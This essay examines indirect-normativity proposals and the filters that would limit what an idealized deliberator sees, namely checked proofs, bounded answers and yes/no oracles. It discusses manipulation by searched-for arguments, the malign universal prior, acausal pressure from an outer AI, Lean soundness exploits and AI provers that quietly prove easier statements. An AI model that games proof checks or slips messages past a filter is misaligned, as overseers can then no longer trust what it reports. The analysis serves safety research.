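# Restricting what an idealized deliberator sees of its own computations: checked proofs, bounded answers and yes/no oracles

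## A specified human with an unlimited computer

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. One approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named *indirect normativity*, is to give the AI a procedure that would arrive at the right goal instead of stating the goal itself. Nobody knows how to write down human values in a form a machine could use, but somebody might manage to write down a process that would find them if it ran for long enough. In one family of proposals, that process is a particular person's thinking. The designers would start with a mathematical description of him, imagine him at the terminal of a computer with unlimited power, let him think for as long as he likes, and make the AI's goal whatever he concludes.

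The computer is useful but also dangerous, because it can produce any text, argument or simulated mind that a finite program can produce. Some of these could mislead the man at the terminal or change him in ways he would have hated. An obvious precaution is to restrict what he sees, for instance to proofs that a simple program has checked, very short answers, or only a yes or no. How much these restrictions protect him, and how much useful thinking they rule out, depends on exactly what the human and the computer are.

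### Christiano's construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) precisely specified a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without an obviously terrible result. To his knowledge, no one had done this before. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and when he introduced the essay on a forum, he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He thought the specification was useful because a precise definition gives critics something precise to attack.

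The construction has two parts, H and T. H, the human, is the simplest mathematical system that would match high-resolution data collected about a real person's brain. This summary comes from *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which retells the proposal. Nobody has to find H, because this description defines one system, given a fixed way of measuring simplicity, whether or not anyone ever learns which.

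T is the computing environment, and it is a computer only in the mathematician's sense: a rule that says what appears on the screen for each thing typed at the keyboard. A Turing machine with an input tape would do, or a formal specification of the Python language with unlimited memory. The two then take turns. If *h* is the human's state of mind at some moment and *x* is the program he types, the next state is

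h′ = H(h, T(x)),

and so on until he declares himself finished and submits a final output.

In Bostrom's retelling, that output is a value function, a rule for grading possible worlds. Christiano's own version ends in a single number, U, which the AI in the real world (the *outer AI*) tries to maximize. It can try to do this even though U is defined mathematically with no free variables and so has a fixed value. Suppose the last thing the human types is a program that models our world, including the outer AI, and grades how things turned out. The outer AI doesn't know what number comes out, and its own choices are among the things the program grades, so from its perspective, behaving well makes the number higher.

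The outer AI only has to form beliefs about the result of the computation; actually running it would be infeasible. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly. This comparison supports Christiano's proposal more than it may seem to, because mathematicians can estimate that number with a tiny relative error without counting the primes. Similarly, the outer AI could guess that a decent person would still object to torture after a few centuries of thought, and avoid torture on that basis.

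One critic in the 2012 forum discussion questioned whether the AI could really guess that, and proposed a test. The definition would contain a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short fingerprint from which no feasible computation can recover the original, so the definition would begin with a brute-force search for data that matches it. U would be mathematically unchanged. People would still expect torture to score badly because they know where the hash came from, but an AI couldn't work this out from the formula alone. Someone replied that the AI could borrow the models people already have of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an early system could form a usable model of a human even from the plain data, and wondered what it would ask, given that nobody can formalize "torture". I think the hash is a good objection to any AI that studies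 only its definition, but a much weaker one to an AI that also observes the world in which people wrote that definition.

### Why the human gets a computer

Christiano expects the human to begin by using the computer to build himself an extremely pleasant place to work. He also expects the human to create a community to work alongside: emulations of himself, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The serious thinking comes afterwards, and a whole society may do it, so the word *deliberator* covers the original human together with any successors and copies he creates. Christiano was answering a reader who, he said, had left out the computer. That reader took the proposal to mean locking a man in a box for a hundred years with a moral question, and predicted resentment, mental illness and perhaps a wrong answer out of spite.

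Other readers thought this was far too much to ask of one person, who has to create his colleagues, organize them into a productive society and keep his own values from drifting, all before he has anyone to help him. One commenter imagined him giving in to temptation, using the computer to make an attractive companion and then procrastinating endlessly. Small early choices about the environment could also shape every later one. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar point about the model of the brain. Even a seeming engineering detail, such as whether H gets hungry, may alter the ethics that come out, because hunger makes people less charitable but also underlies some of their sympathy for others.

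A more mundane hazard is that the deliberator might type a program that never stops, which would hang his terminal forever. A time limit of a million years per program would prevent this, but Christiano wanted the deliberator to be able, eventually, to run computations of any finite length, and no fixed limit allows that. A reader suggested keeping the limit and adding an instruction that reports whether a given program ever halts, which no ordinary program can work out in every case. Such an instruction is a *yes/no oracle*, a source that answers each formally stated question with one bit. The reader suggested it for convenience rather than safety.

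A later design of the same kind is QACI, short for *question-answer counterfactual interval*, which Tamsin Leake developed in the early 2020s. It starts from a real episode rather than the brain scan Christiano uses. A person receives a question file, works for a fixed interval such as a day, and writes an answer file. The formal definition locates both files inside a mathematical model of the world and specifies what the answer would have been if the question had been different. A day is a short time for settling the future, but an answer can call for a computation or pose a new question for another interval. A chain of intervals can therefore add up to a very long reflection, and the problem of what the person can safely read arises in each one.

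The deliberator may change his mind for good reasons. Christiano pointed out that a man who finds himself with an infinitely powerful computer will soon realize that he is hypothetical, and may revise his views on how much hypothetical people matter. That could be an honest discovery. *Corruption*, as opposed to learning, is a change in the deliberator's conclusions that he would have rejected had he understood its cause. This definition distinguishes being persuaded from being hacked, but it leaves hard cases. For example, a man could reason his way to selfishness, fully aware of what he was doing, and then direct the outer AI to serve him and his simulated friends instead of the rest of us.

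### Where manipulation could come from

The most ordinary danger is that the deliberator's own search for something convincing can mislead him, even if nobody intends to deceive him. Suppose he tires of moral philosophy and writes a program that goes through every text of 1,000 characters, shows each one to a simulated copy of himself, and returns the text that leaves the copy most certain that he has found the true ethics. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are 2^5000 such texts. If only one in 2^1000 of them convinces by trickery, there are still 2^4000 deceptive texts. The winner might be a sound argument, but the program ranks texts by certainty alone, so soundness helps a text only as far as it makes this particular reader more certain. People get by with imperfect resistance to bad arguments because nobody has ever searched a space this large for the argument they are least able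 to resist.

Programs can also contain agents with aims of their own. If the deliberator simulates an Earth-like world to recruit colleagues, its inhabitants may work out that someone is watching and arrange for him to see what suits them. He can foresee this risk because he is looking for intelligent people. The risk is more disturbing when such agents arise in a program he runs for some dull purpose, such as predicting how a sequence of measurements continues.

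The ideal method for that task uses the *universal prior*, which gives each program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The method keeps the programs whose output begins with the measurements so far and lets them vote, by weight, on what comes next. Real computers can't do this. An unlimited computer can approximate it as closely as its user likes. Christiano later argued that this prior is *malign*, and the argument goes roughly like this:

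- Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes intelligent life appears.
- Its members can reason that somebody, somewhere, is consulting the universal prior before an important decision. They can also work out which places in their own universe a short program would most naturally read its output from.
- In those places they write a string that matches the measurements perfectly until the moment that matters, and then says what they want the reader to believe.

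Whether the manipulators win the vote depends on how many bits their program needs compared with an honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of the deliberator's world and then use more bits to find these measurements within it. The manipulators' program has to specify their universe and the place where they write. It needs about 10 more bits if they devote only a thousandth of their effort to this target, and about 30 more if they devote a billionth. But it saves bits on finding the measurements, because the manipulators pick out important decisions by thinking about them. Skeptics object that the manipulators would have to study a huge range of universes to find their targets, and that with so many rivals each would gain so little influence that they might well spend their computing power on something better. A fair reply to the point about rivals is that if competition has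 driven the returns that low, manipulators must already hold most of the weight. But every quantity in the calculation is a guess, and the argument is better at showing that the danger is possible than at showing how large it is.

If the argument holds, it applies to the definition of H as well as to the programs H chooses to run. H is defined as the simplest system that fits some brain data, and finding that system is much the same kind of search. H could therefore be an imitation of the intended human, made by someone else, that matches all the data but can't be trusted beyond it. Restricting what H reads would not help in that case.

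Finally, the outer AI might influence the deliberator merely because he thinks about it. Suppose that before he commits to a final definition, he simulates the outer AI to see how it would respond. In the simulation, it cooperates if the definition is easy to satisfy and wrecks the world otherwise. This puts pressure on him even though the outer AI has sent him no message. Decision theorists call such influence *acausal* because it works through one party's prediction of another, with no chain of cause and effect between them.

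In 2012 a commenter worried that the outer AI would use acausal control to make the hypothetical human settle on a definition that is easy to maximize, and on further thought called this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Someone replied that this reverses the usual problem of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, because the outer AI is already outside and the deliberator has to avoid letting it in. If his process takes no input from the outer AI and never simulates it, the outer AI cannot influence it. Declining to simulate the outer AI is the same precaution as declining to simulate any other hostile AI. The first commenter accepted the point.

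Christiano did not think the deliberator could shut out the outer AI forever. He said that once the deliberator is powerful enough, the deliberator lets the outer AI in, because that is how the deliberator controls it. This follows from how U works, since the final program has to grade what the outer AI does. Another participant tried to save the distinction by saying that the outer AI is supposed to control the value of U but must not control the people preparing U's definition. That seems the right line to draw, but people who want to choose a good definition have every reason to ask how the outer AI would respond to it, and asking exposes them to its influence.

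A later forum post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, probably concerns a related problem. Its writer reported a new objection that Christiano had agreed was serious, but withheld the details because they involved "basilisks", a topic the forum banned. A basilisk is, roughly, an agent that can threaten people only because they have thought through what it would do. One reply held that blackmail is a problem for many AI designs, indirect or not, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an equilibrium in which it fails. Another held that the people inside the definition could notice any problem that people outside can, so only insoluble problems should count against the approach, but this is reassuring only if they notice the problem before they think the dangerous thought.

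Much depends on the outer AI's decision theory, its rule for choosing actions based on its beliefs, because an AI that considered only the causal effects of its actions would have no reason to try any of this. One participant in 2012 wanted people to understand from the start how the AI would use the deliberator's output, because nobody could stop it afterwards. Christiano, however, was not convinced in *Indirect decision theory* that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI.

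### How this differs from an AI in a box

A physical AI in a sealed room might exploit a fault in its chips, signal through its power consumption, or persuade a guard to open the door. The unlimited computer has no chips, power supply or door. It runs each program correctly by definition, so a program escaping from it would be a mathematical contradiction.

An early reader missed this, understandably, and feared that specifying an ideal computer would be as hard as building a safe question-answering AI, since the computer might alter the human to make its explanations go down more easily. But T has no wish to explain anything. It is a rule for executing programs, and any cunning in the system comes from the programs or from the people. The danger therefore lies in what the deliberator runs and what he reads. (The same reader mentioned a stranger route: a program inside the hypothetical might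 influence the outer AI while the outer AI reasons about it. Restrictions on the deliberator's reading don't touch that one.)

### The output filter

An *output filter* is a function *f* from a computation's result to what the deliberator sees. In the notation above, the human's next state becomes

h′ = H(h, f(T(x))),

and the unrestricted proposal is the special case in which *f* changes nothing. The filter may also take account of the question he asked. Its three main forms are these:

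- A proof filter shows a string only if a *proof checker*, a program that accepts nothing but valid formal proofs of a given statement, accepts it.
- A length filter shows at most *k* bits, so that no more than 2^*k* different answers of full length can ever appear on the screen.
- A yes/no filter shows a single bit in reply to a formally stated question.

All of these filters restrict what the deliberator reads, but not which computations he runs. The search still turns up the persuasive text, and the inhabitants of a simulated world still scheme, but they can reach him only through what *f* allows him to see. No filter stops him from imagining the outer AI unaided.

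The filter also has to cover everyone whose judgment feeds into the conclusion. If one colleague reads raw output and then talks to the others, the restriction achieves very little. A strict filter also conflicts with the first things Christiano expected the deliberator to do. A garden, a friend's face and an evening's conversation are all long outputs that no proof checker could certify, so the deliberator could not get them from the computer. Whoever writes the specification must either supply the garden and the friends in advance or leave him alone with a terminal that prints only ones and zeros.

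## What a mechanical proof check guarantees

The program behind a proof filter checks *formal proofs*, which are finite lists of lines in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Each line must be an axiom, an assumption stated in the theorem, or something that follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Checking a formal proof takes no judgment because it can't leave gaps for the reader to fill, as a proof in a mathematics journal can.

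The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates what a proof is for with a fact simple enough to check here in full: the sum of two even numbers is always even. Let every letter stand for a whole number, and let "x is even" abbreviate "there is a c such that x = 2·c". The proof has five lines:

1. x = 2·a (assumption: x is even)
2. y = 2·b (assumption: y is even)
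3. 2·a + 2·b = 2·(a + b) (axiom)
4. x + y = 2·(a + b) (from line 3, using lines 1 and 2)
5. x + y is even (from line 4, by the definition)

A proof checker works down the list. At line 3 it substitutes 2, a and b for p, q and r in the axiom p·q + p·r = p·(q + r) and compares the result with the line symbol by symbol. At line 4 it replaces 2·a with x and 2·b with y, as lines 1 and 2 allow, and compares again. Line 5 matches the definition of "even" with a + b in place of c. If line 4 had ended in 2·(a·b), the symbols would have differed and the checker would have rejected the whole list. These few comparisons prove the result for infinitely many sums, and they don't require the checker to have any concept of number.

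Most of the recent evidence about checkers comes from Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, a statement is a type, a proof is a program of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the types match. A small piece of code called the *kernel* does this checking. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes a similar design, the LCF approach, which Robin Milner pioneered and which lets users write any code they like to construct proofs without compromising correctness. Only the kernel can turn a candidate proof into a theorem, so a bug in the code that searches for proofs wastes time but doesn't produce false theorems.

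If a correct checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms no matter who wrote the proof, even if it was a scheming inhabitant of a simulated world. This is why the proof filter appeals to a deliberator that can't trust its own computations.

### The verdict, the statement and the text

A filter built on a proof checker could show the deliberator only a yes or no. He types a statement, and a program searches for a proof that the checker accepts. A yes means that such a proof exists. If the answer is no, the statement could be false, true but unprovable from these axioms, or provable only by a proof longer than any the program tried.

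The filter could instead release a statement together with its verdict, so that a program chooses what to prove. The deliberator may then learn something he would never have thought to ask about, but the program also determines the subject and wording of what he reads.

Releasing the proof text as well might let him understand *why* the theorem holds, though recent proofs make this look optimistic. In August 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude finished in about eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks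 on that code establish that it proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Releasing the text also creates a risk, because a theorem has many proofs and whoever selects one can hide a message in the selection.

Proof text can also be dangerous to the checker. A Lean source file can redefine Lean's syntax and run arbitrary code while Lean is still processing it, so a checker that processes the file may run harmful code written by whoever submitted the proof. Max and Thomas raise this concern in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), which announces a bet on whether an AI will get a false proof past the experts. The unlimited computer has no disk to infect, but a submitted program could still alter the checking program if the two share memory. It is safer for the checker to read a file that lists definitions and proofs as plain data, with nothing to execute.

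### The axioms

If the checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. But if the axioms contradict one another, every statement follows from them, so acceptance is no evidence that a statement is true. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. Gödel showed, however, that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the deliberator has to take the axioms' consistency partly on trust.

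A more mundane risk is that a proof relies on an extra axiom without anyone noticing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents a tiny bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. Lean lets a proof take the result of running compiled code as an axiom, and this proof used a function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. The proof could therefore show that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could derive any statement, including Fermat's theorem.

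The kernel worked correctly here. Citing compiled code adds an axiom, roughly that the compiled program agrees with its definition, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed it alongside the three standard ones. A filter with a fixed list of permitted axioms would have rejected the proof. The fault was a disagreement between two programs that were supposed to compute the same thing, so perfect hardware alone would not have prevented it.

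A theorem that a proof assumes also works like an axiom. In the Fermat project, the platform checked each theorem separately and assumed the ones it depended on, so two theorems that relied on each other could both have passed without either being proved. The plan for the independent recheck therefore included confirming that the dependencies were not circular. Rute (2025), advising people who bring AI-written proofs to the Lean community, would not forbid extra axioms but warned that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

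### The checker's own code

A kernel is short, but one missing comparison in it can be enough to let someone prove a falsehood. Lean's developers publish tests for such errors. One of them, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, concerns the rules for calculating with natural numbers, which a proof file lists when it defines those numbers. A checker should construct the rules itself and compare its version with the file's. If it compares the file's rules with themselves, they will always match, and an attacker can supply a false rule and derive a contradiction. Another, *Test "level-imax-leq"*, catches checkers that overlook a "+1" in a comparison and so accept a claim amounting to 1 ≤ 0. Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, failed this test until the bug was fixed.

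The most instructive failure involved the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Three days later the Lean developers (2026) released version 4.32.2. According to the release notes, a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. This worked even with *comparator*, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

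De Moura described the mechanism in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). The auxiliary type that the kernel generates for certain nested data types omitted parameters that appeared in none of the data type's fields. The kernel never checked those parameters, so an attacker could put an ill-formed expression in one and obtain a proof of a contradiction. Nanoda, which was written independently, did check them, but the version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug and failed to verify a type name somewhere else. The false proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the older nanoda would accept where the kernel did not check.

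The bug was real, but it did little damage, and the person who demonstrated it wanted people to notice. De Moura's team had a fix within an hour of receiving the formal report. According to Max, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. He also describes the stunt as part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a rival checker that Kumar co-wrote.

### Why unlimited search is the hardest test

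Suppose a checker has a flaw that makes it wrongly accept only one string in 2^200 as a proof of a given false statement. Testing would never reveal the flaw, because even a billion random strings a second since the Big Bang would come to fewer than 2^90. Honest mathematicians wouldn't run into it either, because their mistakes are unrelated to the flaw.

Suppose the deliberator asks his unlimited computer whether any string of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, is an accepted proof of that false statement. About 2^800 of the 2^1000 such strings trigger the flaw, so an exhaustive search will find one and he will see "yes". If the axioms are sound, a false statement has no genuine proof, so every string the search finds must trigger the flaw. If the flaw works for every statement, he will also see "yes" when he asks about the opposite, so he can't use the check to tell which statement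 is true.

People who use Lean today are far from exhaustive search, but they are moving in that direction. Six days before the fix for the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) had issued another fix, for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, although that bug did not get past comparator. In the Collatz case, two people found bugs in two checkers at nearly the same time. De Moura reports that his colleague Joachim Breitner suspects this happened because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. This is a hypothesis about a small number of cases, but it would explain why people found the bugs only then, though they had been there all along.

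Max expects training to make this worse. AI developers can use Lean to automatically reward a model for each accepted proof, which also rewards invalid proofs that Lean accepts. He bet Thomas $256 that within a year somebody would publish an AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still takes 48 hours or more to expose as invalid.

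Thomas bet against him, though he too expects more bugs and more cheating. He thinks an exploit tends to be brittle. Experts can examine the inert file in many ways, and a fake that fools the kernel will probably look strange under some other inspection. For instance, when somebody writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. This is a reasonable defence for a community with access to the file, but a deliberator who sees only the verdict can't examine the file and would have to devise and program the inspections in advance.

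### Better checkers

Requiring several independent checkers to accept the same string makes the shortest fake proof longer, but it rules out fakes only if no string can trigger all the checkers' flaws at once. If two checkers each wrongly accept one string in 2^200, and their flaws are unrelated, both wrongly accept about one string in 2^400. That is still about 2^600 of the strings that are 1,000 bits long.

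The fake Collatz proof relied on two different bugs, not a shared one. It therefore isn't ruled out by the claim in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* is more careful in saying that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is correct about the proof's steps, but two checkers did have unnoticed bugs at the same time a few months earlier. De Moura still defends independent checking because the fake needed two bugs and failed against an up-to-date nanoda. The checkers' code must also be independent, since another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

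A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) explains how this works for Milawa, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 2,000 lines. The proof starts from the meaning of statements in Milawa's logic, then shows that the rules of inference preserve truth and that the kernel follows those rules. It also covers the system that runs the kernel, down to the individual instructions of an x86 processor. The deliberator, whose computer never makes an error, could skip those lower levels.

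Some evidence suggests that verified software is unusually reliable. Myreen (2019) quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in the verified part of CompCert, a compiler, and found no case where it produced wrong code. Every other compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once. Six years of random testing can cover only a tiny fraction of 2^200 strings, so assurance about all of them has to come from the proof of correctness.

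The proof that a checker is correct must itself be checked, by a second checker that may have flaws of its own. Those flaws are less of a risk because the second checker only has to handle one proof, while an unverified checker has to withstand every string in an exhaustive search. If people wrote the proof honestly, it could exploit a flaw in the second checker only by accident. This advantage disappears if the deliberator asks the unlimited computer to find the correctness proof, because the exhaustive search is then run against the second checker.

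The deliberator has one test that no real user has. He can go through every string up to some length and ask whether the checker accepts any of them as a proof that 0 = 1. If it accepts none, then up to that length no contradiction in the axioms and no flaw in the checker yields a proof of 0 = 1. The test also catches many fake proofs of other statements, because if such a statement has a genuine disproof, joining it to the fake proof would normally give an accepted proof that 0 = 1. The test can still miss a fake proof if the checker would reject it inside a longer proof, or if the false statement has no genuine disproof. For example, the axioms may be too weak to disprove a false claim that a certain program halts. The test also covers only the lengths he has searched, so he should refuse longer proofs.

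### What the statement says

Even a perfect checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. In the proof about even numbers, every letter stood for a whole number. If the letters could also stand for fractions, every number would count as "even" (7 = 2·3.5, for example). The same five lines would still pass and the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer be about even numbers.

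The mistake can do more harm with a word like "safe". Suppose the deliberator wants a useful program that won't tamper with his notes. He defines a safe program as one that never alters the file containing them, and searches for a useful program with a proof that it is safe. The search might return one that leaves the file alone but shows him an argument that persuades him to rewrite the notes himself. The proof is valid, so further checking would find no error. An exhaustive search can find gaps in a definition just as it can find bugs in a checker, because any program that exploits a gap in the definition counts as a solution.

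Smaller gaps of this kind are easy to find in real work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using AI systems to verify cryptographic code. One function decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol, and an AI proved two theorems about it, each stating that its answer never exceeds a certain limit. A function that always answered 0 would satisfy both theorems and never shrink anything. The Lean version of the second theorem also covers only the case in which no further input is waiting, but the English description omits this restriction. The code appears to respect the limit in the other case too, but a reader who relied on the English would have believed that the AI had proved more than it had. The paper acknowledges that a formal proof covers every input, but only for the property the engineer specified.

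AI systems can also change the statement being proved. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. Rute mentions a cruder method, which is to put contradictory assumptions in the file before the theorem, where a reader may not look. The theorem is then proved only under conditions that can never all hold.

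To use Comparator, a person writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and the tool confirms that the submission proves that statement and not a similar one. It extracts the submitted proof as data and never loads the submitter's compiled code. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs accepts solutions that pass this check, even if nobody can read them. If the person writes the wrong statement in the trusted file, Comparator won't catch the error.

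The best protection against proving the wrong statement is a goal short enough to read. In the Fermat project, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers for n greater than 2. Someone who understands that line and the few definitions behind it can ignore the other 13 million lines, including any mistakes in the intermediate statements. There were several such mistakes. On the last day, one Claude agent approved a lemma as true, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Errors like that waste time but don't threaten the result, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false lemma. It will, however, accept a valid proof of a goal that is true but means the wrong thing.

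The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already takes more reading, because it relies on definitions in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that verified Alpöge's proof certified the statement as well as the proof. Two of the proof checkers they used come with formal proofs of their own correctness. Torres matches this work to four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can mostly answer the last three. Answering the first took people who knew the mathematics, and they had more than a century of agreement about what the hypothesis says.

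The deliberator would have no such agreement to rely on when he asks whether a program might corrupt him. Fermat's theorem can be stated using only addition, powers and the positive integers. But corruption depends on what he would have rejected, so a faithful formal statement would have to refer to H, the model of his own brain, and to what H would conclude after learning certain facts. To understand a theorem about his own corruption, he would have to know what a formal model of himself means, and he would be relying on the judgment that the theorem is supposed to protect.

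## Yes/no answers and the number of questions allowed

A proof filter that shows only its verdict gives the deliberator one bit for each statement he types. A yes/no oracle does the same for other formally stated questions. He sees no text that could hide a message, but he can ask more than one question, so his safety depends on how many he may ask as well as on how short each answer is.

### Questions that a program can settle

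A kind of question is *decidable* if one program answers every question of that kind correctly and always stops. Examples are whether a number is prime, whether a statement has a proof of at most a million characters, and whether a program stops within 10^100 steps. In each case there are finitely many possibilities, and the unlimited computer can check them all.

The last two questions become much harder without their limits. If a program eventually halts, the computer can find this out by running it. If it runs forever, running it never shows this, because the computer can't rule out that it will halt later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Likewise, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, however long.

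Some decidable questions concern the deliberator himself. H is a mathematical system, so the computer can work out by simulation whether H would call a given text convincing after reading it for an hour. But it can't always predict what he will do after he reads the reply. If he asks "Will I press 1 next?" and has resolved to press 1 only if the answer is no, neither answer can be correct. A program that simulated his whole situation would have to simulate the computer running that same program, and would never finish. He can safely ask only about a copy of himself whose circumstances don't include the answer.

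### Answers from an untrusted prover

People with ordinary computers can't go through 10^100 cases, so they would need help from something cleverer. A forum essay about AI in a sealed box considers how they could get that help from an AI they don't trust. The AI does the hard work, a small program checks the result, and only the outcome of the check leaves the box.

The essay calls its first version an *NP-Oracle AI*. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes has a *certificate*, a string that lets a simple program confirm the answer in *polynomial time*. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true/false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula combines its variables with "and", "or" and "not".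 With 20 variables there are 2^20 possible assignments, about a million, but checking any one of them is quick. The AI gives an assignment to the checker, which tests it, prints a 1 if it works, and discards it.

The AI can't make the checker print a 1 for an unsatisfiable formula. If a bit comes out, the question alone determines it. But if the checker never prints a 1, the formula may be unsatisfiable, or the AI may have failed to find a satisfying assignment or withheld one.

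A "no" answer needs a different kind of support, because usually no short string can show that a million assignments all fail. The essay's second version, the *IP-Oracle AI*, uses an *interactive proof*, in which the checker questions the AI and picks some of the questions at random. The method first turns the formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and replacing "a and b" with a·b, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with a + b − a·b. The polynomial equals 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other. If its values over all assignments add up to 0, the formula is unsatisfiable.

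Take the formula "a and b", which becomes a·b. Its four values add up to 1. Suppose the AI claims that they add up to 0:

1. The checker asks for the sum as an expression in a alone, with both values of b already added in. The honest reply is a·0 + a·1 = a. At a = 0 and a = 1 this gives 0 + 1 = 1, which would expose the false claim, so the AI must send something else, such as 1 − 2a.
2. The checker picks a random number r and puts it in place of a. The expressions a and 1 − 2a agree only at a = 1/3. For any other r, the AI must now defend a false value, 1 − 2r, for the sum of r·b over both values of b.
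3. The checker asks for the expression in b alone. The honest reply is r·b, but its two values add up to r instead of 1 − 2r, so the AI has to lie again.
4. The checker picks a random number s, puts it in place of b, works out r·s itself, and compares this with the value of the AI's expression. The lie survives only if the two happen to agree at s.

A real checker does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. If each of 20 variables occurs at most 60 times in the formula and the prime is around 10^18, a false claim passes the check with probability about one in 800 trillion. The check takes 20 rounds, although the claim covers about a million assignments.

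More elaborate versions of this exchange can settle much harder problems. IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time checker can settle by questioning a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in many board games on boards of any size. The two classes are the same, a theorem written IP = PSPACE. This result depends on the checker using randomness, because a checker that uses none can settle only the problems in NP.

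In practice, the AI may not be able to solve every problem in PSPACE, and the essay leaves open how much extra work the prover must do for the exchange.

### What an unlimited computer changes

The deliberator doesn't need a prover, because his computer can find the answer itself. For a formula with 20 variables, it tries all 1,048,576 assignments and prints 1 if any of them satisfies the formula. A PSPACE problem takes longer, but the computer can also solve it directly. A program with m bits of memory has finitely many possible states, so if it runs for more steps than it has states, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. The computer can answer any decidable question without a prover, and a no is as trustworthy as a yes, provided that he wrote the program correctly.

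He would be unwise to use an interactive proof instead, because everything his computer does follows from what he types, so it has no source of randomness. Suppose he fixes r = 5 in the example above and searches for a series of replies that the checker would accept. The search will soon find −(5/9)·(1 − 2a), which adds up to 0 over a = 0 and a = 1, as the false claim requires, and equals 5 at a = 5, as the correct expression does, so the checker accepts the false claim. A random test protects against false replies chosen without knowledge of the test, but an exhaustive search tries replies until one passes, just as it can find strings that trigger a flaw in a proof checker.

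Plain enumeration removes the dishonest prover, but an agent can still determine the answer if the question is about that agent. Suppose the deliberator asks whether a close approximation to the universal prior assigns the next measurement a probability above one half of being 1. The oracle will correctly report the result. But if Christiano's argument about that prior is right, the inhabitants of some simulated universe may have arranged that result, in which case the correct answer would mislead the deliberator about his measurements.

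With correct programs and unlimited time, what the deliberator can learn about decidable questions depends on which ones he can state. The essay also treats the lack of mathematical definitions as the main obstacle to using its oracles. Finding proofs, designing software to a specification and breaking ciphers all look feasible, because people can write down what counts as success. The essay leaves open whether anyone could do this for molecular machines. "Is this a wise way to live?" is even harder to define, because nobody has a candidate definition to test.

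### Rebuilding a long answer from single bits

A reader of the essay objected that a single bit would hardly help an engineer, because a yes might prove that a molecular machine meeting the specification exists, but designing it could still be extremely hard. The reply was that repeated questions can extract the design.

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

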